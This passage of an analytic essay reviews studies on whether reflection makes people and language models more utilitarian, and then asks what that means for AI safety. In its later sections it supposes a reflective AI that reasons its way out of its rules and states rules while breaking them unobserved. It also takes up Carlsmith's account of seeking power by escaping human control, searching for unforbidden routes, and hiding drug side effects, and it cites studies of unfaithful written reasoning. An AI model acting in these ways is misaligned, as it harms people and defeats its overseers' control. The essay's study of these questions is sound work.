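| Riverside, 2020 | 52% of purchases contained meat | 45% | 52% before and after |
| Riverside, second study | 51% | 42% | No change |
| Jalil and colleagues | about 58% | about 54% | about 65–67% throughout |

A fall from 52% to 45% could mean that about one student in eight gave up meat entirely, or that everyone bought about an eighth less. The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.022), but this analysis counted each purchase separately. Because one student's purchases tend to be alike, the result is probably less certain than the *p*-value implies. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant and found no effect there. In each group, 10% of those who used the voucher bought a meal without meat.

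The teaching also exposed students to influences other than argument. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians and knew what the researchers hoped to test, and some told their students what they ate. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that the example of assistants and classmates had the most influence, followed by the video and then rational argument. His co-authors thought that reason might have played a larger part.

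Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. This time 730 students read Rachels's article, their teaching assistants had different diets, and only half of the discussion groups watched a video. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it, with no detectable difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't. At the end of the class, 39% pledged anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Meat purchases fell among the 113 students with receipts but not among 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The fall may have been larger among those who saw the video.

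So the video was not needed to change opinions. The study still can't separate the effect of Rachels's argument from that of the discussion that followed, in which students could see what their classmates thought. And every student who answered the questionnaires had taken the class, so we can't tell how much opinions would have changed without it.

The effects on purchases lasted for weeks at least. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign that students in the first study went back to buying more meat during the two months of monitoring. The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up of the second. The best evidence on duration comes from Jalil and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Schwitzgebel and colleagues. Jalil's team followed 215 students in economics classes at Occidental College for an academic year. Students in half of the classes heard about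 the effects of meat on the climate and on health. They bought less meat straight afterwards, but slowly returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year.

### Reasons that come after a decision

In another series of experiments, Stanley and colleagues had people decide what to do in a moral dilemma and then evaluate reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. According to Ng and colleagues, people rarely changed their decisions, even after considering reasons against them. Reasons may have more influence before people decide. In Ng and colleagues' own experiments, thinking about reasons first made people's answers conform more closely to moral norms.

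The students who read Rachels had also been eating meat for years, so an earlier commitment doesn't always stop people from changing their minds. A likely difference is that Rachels told them something new, as many may never have thought about how factory farms treat animals. Someone who has just read a dilemma already knows what is at stake on each side, and a list of reasons mostly repeats it. The students also had about a week before they gave their opinions, and nobody asked them to reverse a decision they had made a minute earlier.

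### Which way the arguments pushed

Rachels argues that people should care about the suffering of animals as well as their own enjoyment. This is a step towards impartial concern, but non-consequentialists can take it too. Singer opposes factory farming as a utilitarian, while Tom Regan opposed it because he thought animals have rights. A student could accept Rachels's whole argument and still refuse to push the man off the bridge. The change in opinion also seems to have been narrow, since the two groups in the first study did not differ detectably in their views on casual sex or on downloading music illegally.

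Singer's article on charity makes the more demanding claim that it is unethical to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty. Students who read it were less inclined than those who had studied meat to say they planned to avoid such spending (*d* = −0.25), although Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the article to make students more critical of it. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether such spending was unethical or something to feel guilty about.

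The students may have reacted against being told how to spend their money. They may also have understood better than the others how much the argument requires, because Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The second explanation would fit Gouiran and Cova's finding that good reasoners demand less self-sacrifice. But the questionnaire asked about spending plans, and what people say about luxuries is a poor guide to what they would do if someone asked them for a donation. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed studies of actual behavior in a draft also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Two economics studies of donations to student charities and two laboratory studies of honesty suggested no overall effect of ethics teaching, but he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

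Researchers have done less to test arguments for keeping moral rules. Rachels and Singer both argue for doing more to prevent suffering, and the strong argument in Paxton, Ungar and Greene's experiment challenged the rule against incest. Researchers would have to give some people a strong case for sacrificing one person to save five, and others an equally strong case against it, to find out whether argument makes people more consequentialist or just moves them towards whichever side is argued better. Students who read only a good defence of rights might become less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, just as students who read only Rachels became more critical of eating meat.

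### What ethicists do

Professional ethicists have heard far more arguments than these students, and their opinions differ from other people's on some questions. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey in which almost 60% of ethics professors said eating mammal meat is wrong. Just under 45% of other philosophers agreed, as did 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in how often they said they ate meat.

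Schwitzgebel and his colleague Joshua Rust found no difference in many other kinds of conduct either. Ethicists were no more likely than comparable professors to give to charity, donate blood, answer students' emails or return library books, and their peers did not rate them as morally better overall. But people who find it hard to behave well might be especially drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it.

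Two things might explain why a 50-minute class changed what students bought when a career in ethics apparently doesn't change what professors eat. The effect of an argument on behaviour may wear off, as it did at Occidental College, while the opinion remains. The classes may also have worked partly because students were with others who were considering the same change, while a professor may read about factory farming alone.

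## Do language models give more utilitarian answers when they reason?

Tests so far don't show that reasoning generally shifts language models towards utilitarian answers. Many models can now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so researchers can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times with reasoning on or off. This tests the effect of reasoning more directly than deadlines and memory tasks do in people. Some reasoning models give answers in favour of the push in Footbridge more often than models that answer at once, but this depends heavily on the wording, and switching reasoning on changes few of a model's answers.

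### Comparing different models

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models from 2024: o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, which doesn't. In Switch, o1-mini said yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. In Footbridge, o1-mini approved of the push 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The researchers asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic, but acknowledged that they had tried only one wording.

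In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and o3, as well as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With the original wording, o3-mini approved of pulling the lever every time and GPT-4o only 30% of the time. But GPT-4o said no in only 21% of its responses, and in the other 49% it refused to answer or discussed the problem without choosing.

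The original prompt left out the story. It included the words "You know the Trolley Problem", the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich tried three other versions 100 times each: one with the order of "yes" and "no" reversed, one with the full story, and one with a question about whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers.

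| | Original | Order reversed | Story told in full | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
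| Footbridge: o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever every time when the prompt included the story, so its low approval rate with the original wording can't reflect a settled objection to doing so. This result removes the evidence that reasoning matters in Switch, but it doesn't prove that reasoning has no effect there, because a model that already approves every time can't become more utilitarian.

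Himmelreich also points out that GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer every time when it answered without reasoning. But when he reworded the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still said yes 91% of the time. The first result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini may tend to say yes to questions about the lever.

The footbridge results give the hypothesis some support. When the prompt described the scenario as a story, o3-mini approved of the push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never did. With the original wording, the reasoning models mostly refused to answer, which hid this difference. But o3 approved only 9% of the time when the prompt named the dilemma and asked whether pushing was permissible. Anyone who thinks one should push must also think pushing is permissible, so o3's answers don't fit a single view of the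 case.

The same prompt can produce different results over time. GPT-4o's approval in Switch stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% within the first session, but fell to 14% nine days later. OpenAI reported the same model version on both dates, but Himmelreich suspects that the company changed the safety filters or other software around the model.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o and o3 also differ in how OpenAI trained them. Two reasoning models can differ just as much. With the original wording, o1-mini approved of the push 40% of the time, while its closest successor, o3-mini, approved 3% of the time.

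### Switching reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared each model's verdicts with reasoning on and off. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. If the weights are the same in both modes, differences in training can't explain a change in the verdict.

In April 2026, Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, pandemic triage, academic cheating and flag desecration. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The models also chose a label, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological", for the moral theory behind their answer. Reasoning length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

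| | Average reasoning per answer | Verdicts changed | Theory labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 tokens | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Across all five models, about 25 of 499 verdicts, or 5%, changed when the models reasoned. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so repeating the questions without reasoning would probably also have changed a few majority verdicts. Madur didn't report how many verdicts changed in a repeat like this, which would show how many of the 25 changes reasoning caused.

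Madur does not report whether the changed verdicts became more or less utilitarian. For many scenarios, the question would have no clear answer. For example, a model might permit someone to desecrate a flag because it harms nobody or because people have a right to free expression.

The theory labels show which way answers shifted with reasoning, but the direction varied between models and no shift was statistically significant. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled 48% of its answers utilitarian, up from 43%, and 47% deontological, up from 46%. GPT-5.5 used both labels more often and the less common labels less often. The other three models hardly changed.

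Reasoning may have had more effect on the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without it. These include Footbridge, where only Gemini 3 Flash approved of the push. On average, 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed on these scenarios without reasoning and 6.7 with it. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared on a second try, even without reasoning. On the scenarios where all five models had agreed, reasoning could only create disagreement, and it did so in four of them.

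The experiment mostly used light reasoning settings. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. The two models that wrote the most also changed the most verdicts, so longer reasoning might have a larger effect. But with only five models, other differences between them could easily explain this pattern.

### Group discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested a different way of making models think longer. They had copies of the same model discuss a dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds and try to agree. Each copy then reflected privately and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable the harmful act was. The researchers compared these ratings with those of models that had judged the dilemma alone. They used six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and two reasoning models,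 QwQ and Qwen3.

All six models rated harmful acts in personal dilemmas like Footbridge as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. On average, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8, so if half of a model's solo ratings were above 4, about 64% would be above 4 after discussion. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

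The result is consistent with longer thought favouring utilitarian answers, but the discussion may have changed the answers for other reasons. The models had instructions to work towards agreement, and each copy read arguments by others. A comparison with a model that reasoned alone for six rounds would better separate the effect of discussion from the effect of more reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the groups became more impartial. Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and write that impartial beneficence rose overall. But their table shows that it fell after discussion in five of the six models, significantly in three, while acceptance of instrumental harm rose significantly in five models. If the table is right, the groups mostly became more willing to accept harm without becoming more concerned for everyone, much like people told to rely on reason.

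### A default against direct harm

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that models usually avoid causing direct harm. They gave ten small and medium-sized models, such as Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.1 8B, 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, and conflicts between humans, animals and robots. In some runs they also gave the models a ranked list of moral priorities to follow.

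All ten models turned the trolley in Switch in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone, nine of the ten chose not to act more than half the time. They did so even when they were instructed to put minimizing harm to humans first. Models followed this instruction even less often when it required throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs.

Singh and colleagues also make the broader claim that nine of the ten models have a "deontological default". They infer this by scoring each model's uninstructed answers against four rankings of moral priorities. Nine models scored highest on a ranking that puts avoiding direct harm to humans first. But they warn against comparing scores across rankings, because some rankings are easier for a cautious model to satisfy. The results for particular stories are better evidence, because they don't rely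 on that comparison.

We can't tell from this default how reasoning affects the answers. Singh and colleagues asked for an urgent decision in some runs and a reflective one in others, but they don't report the results separately.

### How the designs shape the results

These findings can be reconciled. Singh and colleagues measured how often models approve of harm, while Keshmirian and colleagues measured whether discussion raises approval. If a model approves of a direct harm 10% of the time and discussion multiplies the odds of approval by 1.8, approval rises to about 17%. The model has become more utilitarian but still usually rejects the harm. Madur's experiment covers a much wider range of questions, so a change limited to stories like Footbridge would barely affect its totals.

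The studies also count refusals differently. In Pfeffer and colleagues' Footbridge data, o1-mini approved of the push in 40% of its answers and rejected it in 19%. It gave no clear answer in the rest, including 28 cases in which it treated the question as a real crisis and suggested mental health resources. The utilitarian share is 67% if only clear answers count, but 40% under Singh and colleagues' rule, which counts refusals as inaction. That rule makes sense for predicting what happens when a model declines to help, since the trolley still hits the five people. But a refusal isn't evidence that the model's reasoning favours a rule against killing.

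Wording matters too, although studies differ on how much. In Madur's experiment, models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded stories. Himmelreich found much larger shifts when he changed the question or left out the story, and he tested older models.

Looking inside a model may not avoid the problem. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, examined three small models and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished questions about rules from questions about outcomes. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the models' verdicts. But Shi interprets the pattern as a response to how a question is asked, not as a sign that the model has adopted a moral theory. On newly written questions, a classifier based on this activity identified the type only 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search.

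### Safety training and familiar stories

Singh and colleagues attribute the aversion to direct harm to safety training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people judge acceptable. If they are right, a model may reject the push because endorsing it resembles other answers that training discouraged. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test versions of the models from before that training.

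*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did compare models before and after such training, using stories with lower stakes. In one, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater, and a camera is lying in the same water. A robot must choose which to help first, and the other must wait 30 seconds. Waiting would damage the camera but hardly endanger the girl. Four human raters chose the object first in every story like this. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its lowest reasoning effort, chose the person or animal in 31% of its answers, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 47%.

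The Qwen3.5 models already had this preference before the later training, and the training did not reliably weaken it. The training had more effect on their explanations. Among comparable answers that put the person or animal first, the share appealing to a general principle such as "human safety takes priority" rose from 44% to 83%. So models can learn protective answers from ordinary text, and safety training may not explain all their caution. But none of these stories involves having to kill someone, so models' aversion to pushing a man off a bridge could still have a different origin.

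Another problem for trolley studies is that the models have almost certainly seen many discussions of Switch and Footbridge in training. Those discussions often conclude that one should turn the trolley but not push the man, which is also how most models answer. A model could therefore reproduce that conclusion without weighing anything. Madur acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish a model that does this from one that weighs the options. New stories help, but a model may still recognize the old problem in them.

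### Is written reasoning the real reason?

Researchers can read what a model writes before it answers, but that text may leave out what actually determined the answer. Even if the text counts lives and the answer approves of the sacrifice, the model may not have reached its utilitarian answer through the reasoning it wrote. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that written reasoning can systematically misrepresent the causes of an answer, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens even in reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

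One answer in the CORDA experiment shows how poorly a model's justification can support its choice. Command-R 7B was told to put human safety first when responding to a story about a fire that threatened one maintenance worker and four robots. It chose to push the worker off a ledge, explaining that the robots could then help rescue people in the future.

Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models and report a similar mismatch in some of them. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. In 86% of the answers, the models justified their choice with principles from the two highest stages, whereas most adults reason at the fourth. Some models combined these justifications with choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages. That assignment is questionable, because a person can make the same choice, such as refusing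 to steal, out of fear or on principle. Step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to the stages, but this is weak evidence about whether it makes answers more utilitarian, because the stages don't measure that.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning before the model finished its answer. When they added the rule that people or animals come before property, four models chose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often. Reminders of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. When the researchers removed such a rule from reasoning that three Qwen models had written themselves, the models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning did not have this effect.

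These results count against the idea that writing out reasoning naturally leads a model to compare outcomes. In eight stories that the researchers picked because models often favor the person or animal in them, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on always correctly identified which side faced the greater risk, but still chose the person or animal 58% of the time. Reasoning can lead a model to apply a rule as easily as to calculate, as it seemed to do for people who had to think about reasons for their choices.

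### Judgments and actions

In all these experiments, the models only gave answers, and a model's actions may differ from its moral judgments when it controls something. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. Models that score well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict or when they face social pressure. But *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that in conflicts between fairness and loyalty, models' decisions matched their own moral judgments, even though they predicted that people would act differently.

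Two recent studies record models' actions directly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model what someone else ought to do, then gives it a matching task as an agent and records what it does. The paper attributes whether models act on their own judgments to training after pretraining. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model must decide under time pressure, for example when it is monitoring an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It can act at once with a single command to a software tool or wait for a human. Both choices are defensible, so the test measures whether the model chooses consistently rather than which moral theory it follows. Unlike in trolley questions, the model can't avoid the decision by discussing both sides, because the leak continues while it waits.

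## What can the human evidence predict about a reflective AI?

Someone who fears a reflective AI can turn the human findings into an argument with four premises:

1. Reflection moves humans towards consequentialism.
2. Reflection itself causes the change, and not human emotion or the kind of person who chooses to reflect.
3. An AI's reflection resembles human reflection in whatever respect causes the change.
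4. The changed judgments would govern what the AI does.

If all four premises are true, an AI that reflects enough will harm people whenever it calculates that the results would be better. But someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% chance. A low probability wouldn't make AI safe, because a system could become consequentialist in other ways, for example if its developers trained it to pursue a goal regardless of the harm.

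### Would small effects add up?

The experiments only weakly support the claim that reflection moves people towards consequentialism. *Intuitive deontology?* reports an odds ratio of 1.18, which corresponds to a rise in approval from 50% to 54%. Thinking about reasons made people follow norms more closely. Only about three in ten philosophers accept consequentialism.

A pessimist can reply that the four percentage points come from brief extra thought, while an AI might do the equivalent of years of thinking. If the extra thinking in a typical experiment is one dose, and each dose multiplies the odds of approval by 1.18, then ten doses multiply them by 1.18¹⁰ = 5.23. Approval that starts at 50% would rise to 5.23 / 6.23 = 84% after ten doses and 96% after twenty.

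No study shows that doses of reflection compound in this way. Many of the experiments compare people who had a deadline or a distracting task with people who did not, and one can remove a deadline only once. These experiments don't show what happens when people think for much longer than they normally would. The effect might fade. If each dose changes the log odds of approval by half as much as the one before, approval levels off at about 58%. The effect might also reverse. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the highly educated people who were told to consider arguments on both sides judged the push more harshly than the others did.

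Compounding also magnifies any error in the starting figure. The 95% interval around the estimate of 1.18 runs from about 1.10 to 1.27, so approval after ten doses could be anywhere from 71% to 91%. In the smaller meta-analysis, the average effect was slightly below zero after one correction for publication bias, and ten doses of that effect would lower approval to 41%.

Philosophers' answers offer a rough check on whether the doses compound. About 20% of participants in Tinghög and colleagues' experiment approved of the push, and ten compounding doses would raise this to 57%. Among philosophers who chose an option, 28% said that one ought to push, which is a stricter standard than approving of it. Still, if years of study amount to even ten doses, there is little sign of compounding.

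### What causes the change?

If reflection does make some people more utilitarian, whether an AI would change in the same way depends on the cause. Extra thought may help people see the force of an argument, and an AI could respond to the same argument. But if extra thought only gives a feeling of horror time to fade, an AI that never had the feeling would not change for that reason.

The human evidence doesn't settle which of these happens. When Simpson told students to rely on reason, they became both more concerned for outcomes and less averse to harm.

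The correlations between reflection and utilitarian answers are even less useful for prediction, because a third factor may explain them. If an interest in numbers makes people both better at reflection tests and more inclined to judge by the number of lives saved, a system trained heavily on mathematics might give utilitarian answers whether or not it reflects.

The human evidence also doesn't suggest that a smarter system would be more consequentialist, since Bostyn and colleagues found no link between intelligence and utilitarian judgment. But a future AI might differ from all of their participants more than the participants differed from each other.

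### The debunking argument

Even if reflection hardly changes most people's moral judgments, a careful reasoner might discover a good argument for giving up moral rules. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think the psychology of the trolley cases provides one. For most of human evolution, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting or strangling, so we evolved a strong emotional aversion to such violence. Pushing a man off a bridge triggers this aversion, but throwing a switch doesn't. Greene and Singer argue that the distance at which one kills makes no moral difference, so a reflective person should discount the aversion and save the larger number. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it is meant to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from.

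*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) argues that the simplest attempts to discredit the intuition against pushing fail. Showing that the intuition is emotional isn't enough, because emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters morally. Calling it a crude mental shortcut doesn't help either. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability leads people astray because they know the correct answers, but in ethics the correct answers are in dispute. An evolutionary origin can't discredit only this intuition, because evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that five deaths are worse than one.

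The version that Berker takes more seriously depends on the claim that deontological intuitions respond to a morally irrelevant feature, such as how close the killer is to the victim, but it isn't clear that they do. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Pushing the turntable seems about as "up close and personal" as pushing the man off the bridge, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible.

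In 2009 Greene and colleagues proposed a more precise feature, which is harming someone intentionally with the force of one's own muscles. Berker objects that they didn't test obvious counterexamples, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint. He also notes that participants who doubted the plan would save the five were more likely to condemn it, so some may have been judging a different case from the one described.

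Physical contact seems to explain only part of the difference between the push and the switch. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings, replacing the push with a trapdoor narrowed the 2.3-point gap by 0.7 points.

If the rest of the gap reflects something like an objection to using a person as a means, it is much less obvious that people are responding to something irrelevant. Deontologists can also argue that the intuition in favour of the larger number ignores the relevant fact that the benefits and the losses fall on separate people. Deciding who is right takes a moral judgment, which brain scans cannot supply. Berker concludes that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, although it can suggest where to look for the features that drive an intuition. *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory* (Königs 2018) extends the question to dual-process theory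 as a whole.

*Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010) is a reply that Greene described as a work in progress. A defender of the debunking argument can say that people often don't know what drives their judgments, and that experiments can reveal it. If an experiment showed that people condemn the push only because it uses muscle power, nearly everyone would have a reason to distrust that judgment, which they could not have found without the experiment. Berker could accept this much. He agrees that killing with one's bare hands is no worse than killing from a distance, but he denies that deontologists rely on such a crude distinction.

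Kahane and colleagues also criticize the contrast between cool logic and misguided emotion, partly because of the link between utilitarian answers and psychopathic traits. They observe that many people like the abstract idea of promoting everyone's happiness, but reject utilitarianism when they realize it could require killing a patient for his organs. These people reflect on what the principle implies, then count their intuition about the case against it. A defender of Greene and Singer would say that these people should have trusted the principle, but that is the point in dispute.

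### A system without the alarm

A language model has no ancestors who fought at close range, so it may lack the alarm that holds people back from sacrificing someone. The patients with ventromedial damage, who approved of more sacrifices than healthy people, are weak evidence that such a system would become consequentialist as soon as it reflects. Their injury removed part of a mind that had developed with normal emotions, whereas a language model developed without them. Berker also notes that many people with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so losing the alarm doesn't seem to improve judgment.

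A model may lack the alarm, but it learns from the writing of people who have it. That writing contains many refusals to harm innocent people, along with centuries of argument about duties and rights. If Greene and Singer are right, a model that learns to imitate these refusals copies a mistake. But the same writing includes Singer's arguments and the replies to them, and a lack of emotion doesn't determine which of these a reflective model would accept.

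A reflective AI could construct a debunking argument about itself. It might reason that it refuses to endorse the push only because developers rewarded refusals, and that they did so to avoid bad publicity. Berker's objection to the evolutionary argument applies here too, because training also shaped whatever tendency the system has to count lives. A system that came to distrust all its moral tendencies equally would have no reason to prefer consequentialism, but it might still stop following the rules.

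What an AI concludes also depends on how it reflects. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. Someone using this method can keep a rule against killing because it explains a firm judgment about Transplant. Singer rejects the method because he doesn't trust such judgments. An AI that followed him and reasoned only from abstract principles would have fewer grounds for keeping the rule. Which method an AI uses may depend on its training, and we can't predict it from studies of people.

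Experiments on language models are better evidence than any of these analogies, and they have not shown a general shift towards utilitarian answers when models reason. Himmelreich suggests that in Switch, reasoning made OpenAI's models more decisive rather than more utilitarian, and that the models may have a utilitarian default in that story. But these experiments involved short bouts of reasoning about familiar problems, so we can learn little from them about a more capable system that examines its own values for the equivalent of months.

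### Verdicts and goals

If reflection did lead an AI to approve of the push, that would be a judgment about a single story in which someone else has fixed the options, the outcomes are certain, and nothing happens after the choice. To become dangerous in the way many writers on AI fear, a system would have to pursue some result over a long period and choose its own means. It might then gather money, computing power or influence because these are useful for almost any goal. The dilemma experiments don't measure anything like this, and a person can approve of the push without seeking power.

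In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes motivations about long-term outcomes from motivations about actions. The first kind can give an AI system what he calls ambition, a desire for the power it could gain by escaping human control. Aversions to certain kinds of action, such as lying or resisting shutdown, give it inhibition. In these terms, reflection that weakens a rule against harming people reduces inhibition but doesn't create ambition.

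Reduced inhibition still matters if the ambition comes from somewhere else. Suppose a company tells an AI to earn as much money as it can without breaking the law. The AI needs a lasting aim to do this, and unless people catch fraud or make it impossible, only the rule against breaking the law keeps the AI from committing fraud in pursuit of that aim. If the AI reasons its way out of the rule, it becomes dangerous even though its goal hasn't changed.

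For the same reason, the worry still applies even though approval of the push often reflects tolerance of harm more than concern for everyone. Willingness to harm people for a goal is what matters for safety. An AI that runs a drug trial and hides deadly side effects to get the drug approved is dangerous whether it is trying to improve public health or the company's profits. Impartial concern might even restrain it, since it would then count the harm to the patients. A system that became more willing to cause harm without becoming more impartial could therefore be worse than one that accepted all of utilitarianism. When Capraro and colleagues told people to rely on reason, their attitudes became more accepting of harm but no more impartial.

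Keeping the rules doesn't guarantee safety either. Carlsmith describes the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An AI that pursues a long-term goal and has a firm rule against lying may look for a way to gain power without lying. A rule against copying itself to other computers closes off another route, but the AI can search for one that nobody thought to forbid. The more routes it has, the less any list of prohibitions will help, so Carlsmith also wants people to limit what an AI is able to do.

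Some writers expect AIs to abandon rules for reasons unrelated to moral reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that powerful systems will act as if they were maximizing a single, consistent utility function. An agent that doesn't can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Ordinary rules are hard to square with maximizing such a function. An agent with a rule against lying will refuse to lie now even if refusing means it will tell five lies later, so it isn't minimizing how many lies it tells. Carlsmith replies that such an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment, and that the losses from being inconsistent over time may be too small to matter. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI could become consequentialist by becoming more competent, regardless of how reflection affects people.

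### Reflective people who keep their rules

An optimist can reverse the original argument and say that a reflective AI will keep its rules, because many people who have thought about ethics for decades still believe in moral rules. About a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accept deontology, which does refute the idea that reflection must end in consequentialism. One such philosopher would be enough to show that reflection and deontology can coexist in a human mind.

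An AI that reflects may not keep moral rules the way people do. People may keep theirs partly because the thought of breaking them remains upsetting, however good the argument for doing so, and partly because others distrust anyone willing to sacrifice them. An AI might have no equivalent of that feeling. It might face similar social pressure, since developers and users judge its answers, but this could lead it to state the rules and then break them when nobody is watching.

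We also can't use a survey to predict what proportion of reflective AIs will keep their rules. If an AI's moral theory were drawn at random from philosophers' views, it would have about a 30% chance of being consequentialist. But a company can run many thousands of copies of one model, and they would probably all have the same theory. A single mistake in that theory could then affect what every copy does, whereas philosophers disagree too much to all act on the same mistake.

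The rules that reflective people accept may also permit more harm when an AI follows them. Suppose that one important decision in a million puts enough lives at stake for a threshold deontologist to permit killing. A person who makes a thousand important decisions in a lifetime will probably never face such a case, while an AI system that makes ten million a year will face about ten a year. The AI would also make mistakes about when the threshold is met, and even at a person's error rate, those mistakes would do far more damage because it makes so many more decisions.

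Today's models may avoid direct harm for reasons largely unrelated to reflection. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model can recognize a forbidden act, such as killing someone, more easily than it can compare the total harm of several options. If this is why small models follow rules against such acts, they could become more likely to break those rules as they get better at comparing harms, even without finding an argument against them.

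### Would a rule-following AI be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, challenges an assumption behind both arguments so far, that an AI would be safer if it stayed a deontologist. He calls an AI morally aligned if a plausible set of moral rules largely guides its behaviour, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An AI can have either property without the other. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers is immoral but safe, while an AI that sincerely follows a respectable moral theory might still threaten humanity.

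His main example starts from a principle that many deontologists accept, that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits of the same size. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming, then having a child is wrong unless the pleasures greatly outweigh the pains. For example, if the pleasures must be five times as large as the pains, it is wrong to create a life with three times as much pleasure as pain, which most people would call a good life. An AI that accepted this argument would conclude that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

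Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) challenge deontology with a related argument that it implies one should do almost nothing. Even a car journey can slightly change when other people conceive their children, and so which children are born. Those children and their descendants will suffer many harms, which the driver has helped to cause. Someone who stays at home merely allows harm, which most deontologists think is less bad. Unruh (2023) replies, correctly in D'Alessandro's view, that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when, judged beforehand, the act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. This may answer the argument about driving, but the argument against having children doesn't rely on the difference between doing and allowing harm, so it needs a separate answer.

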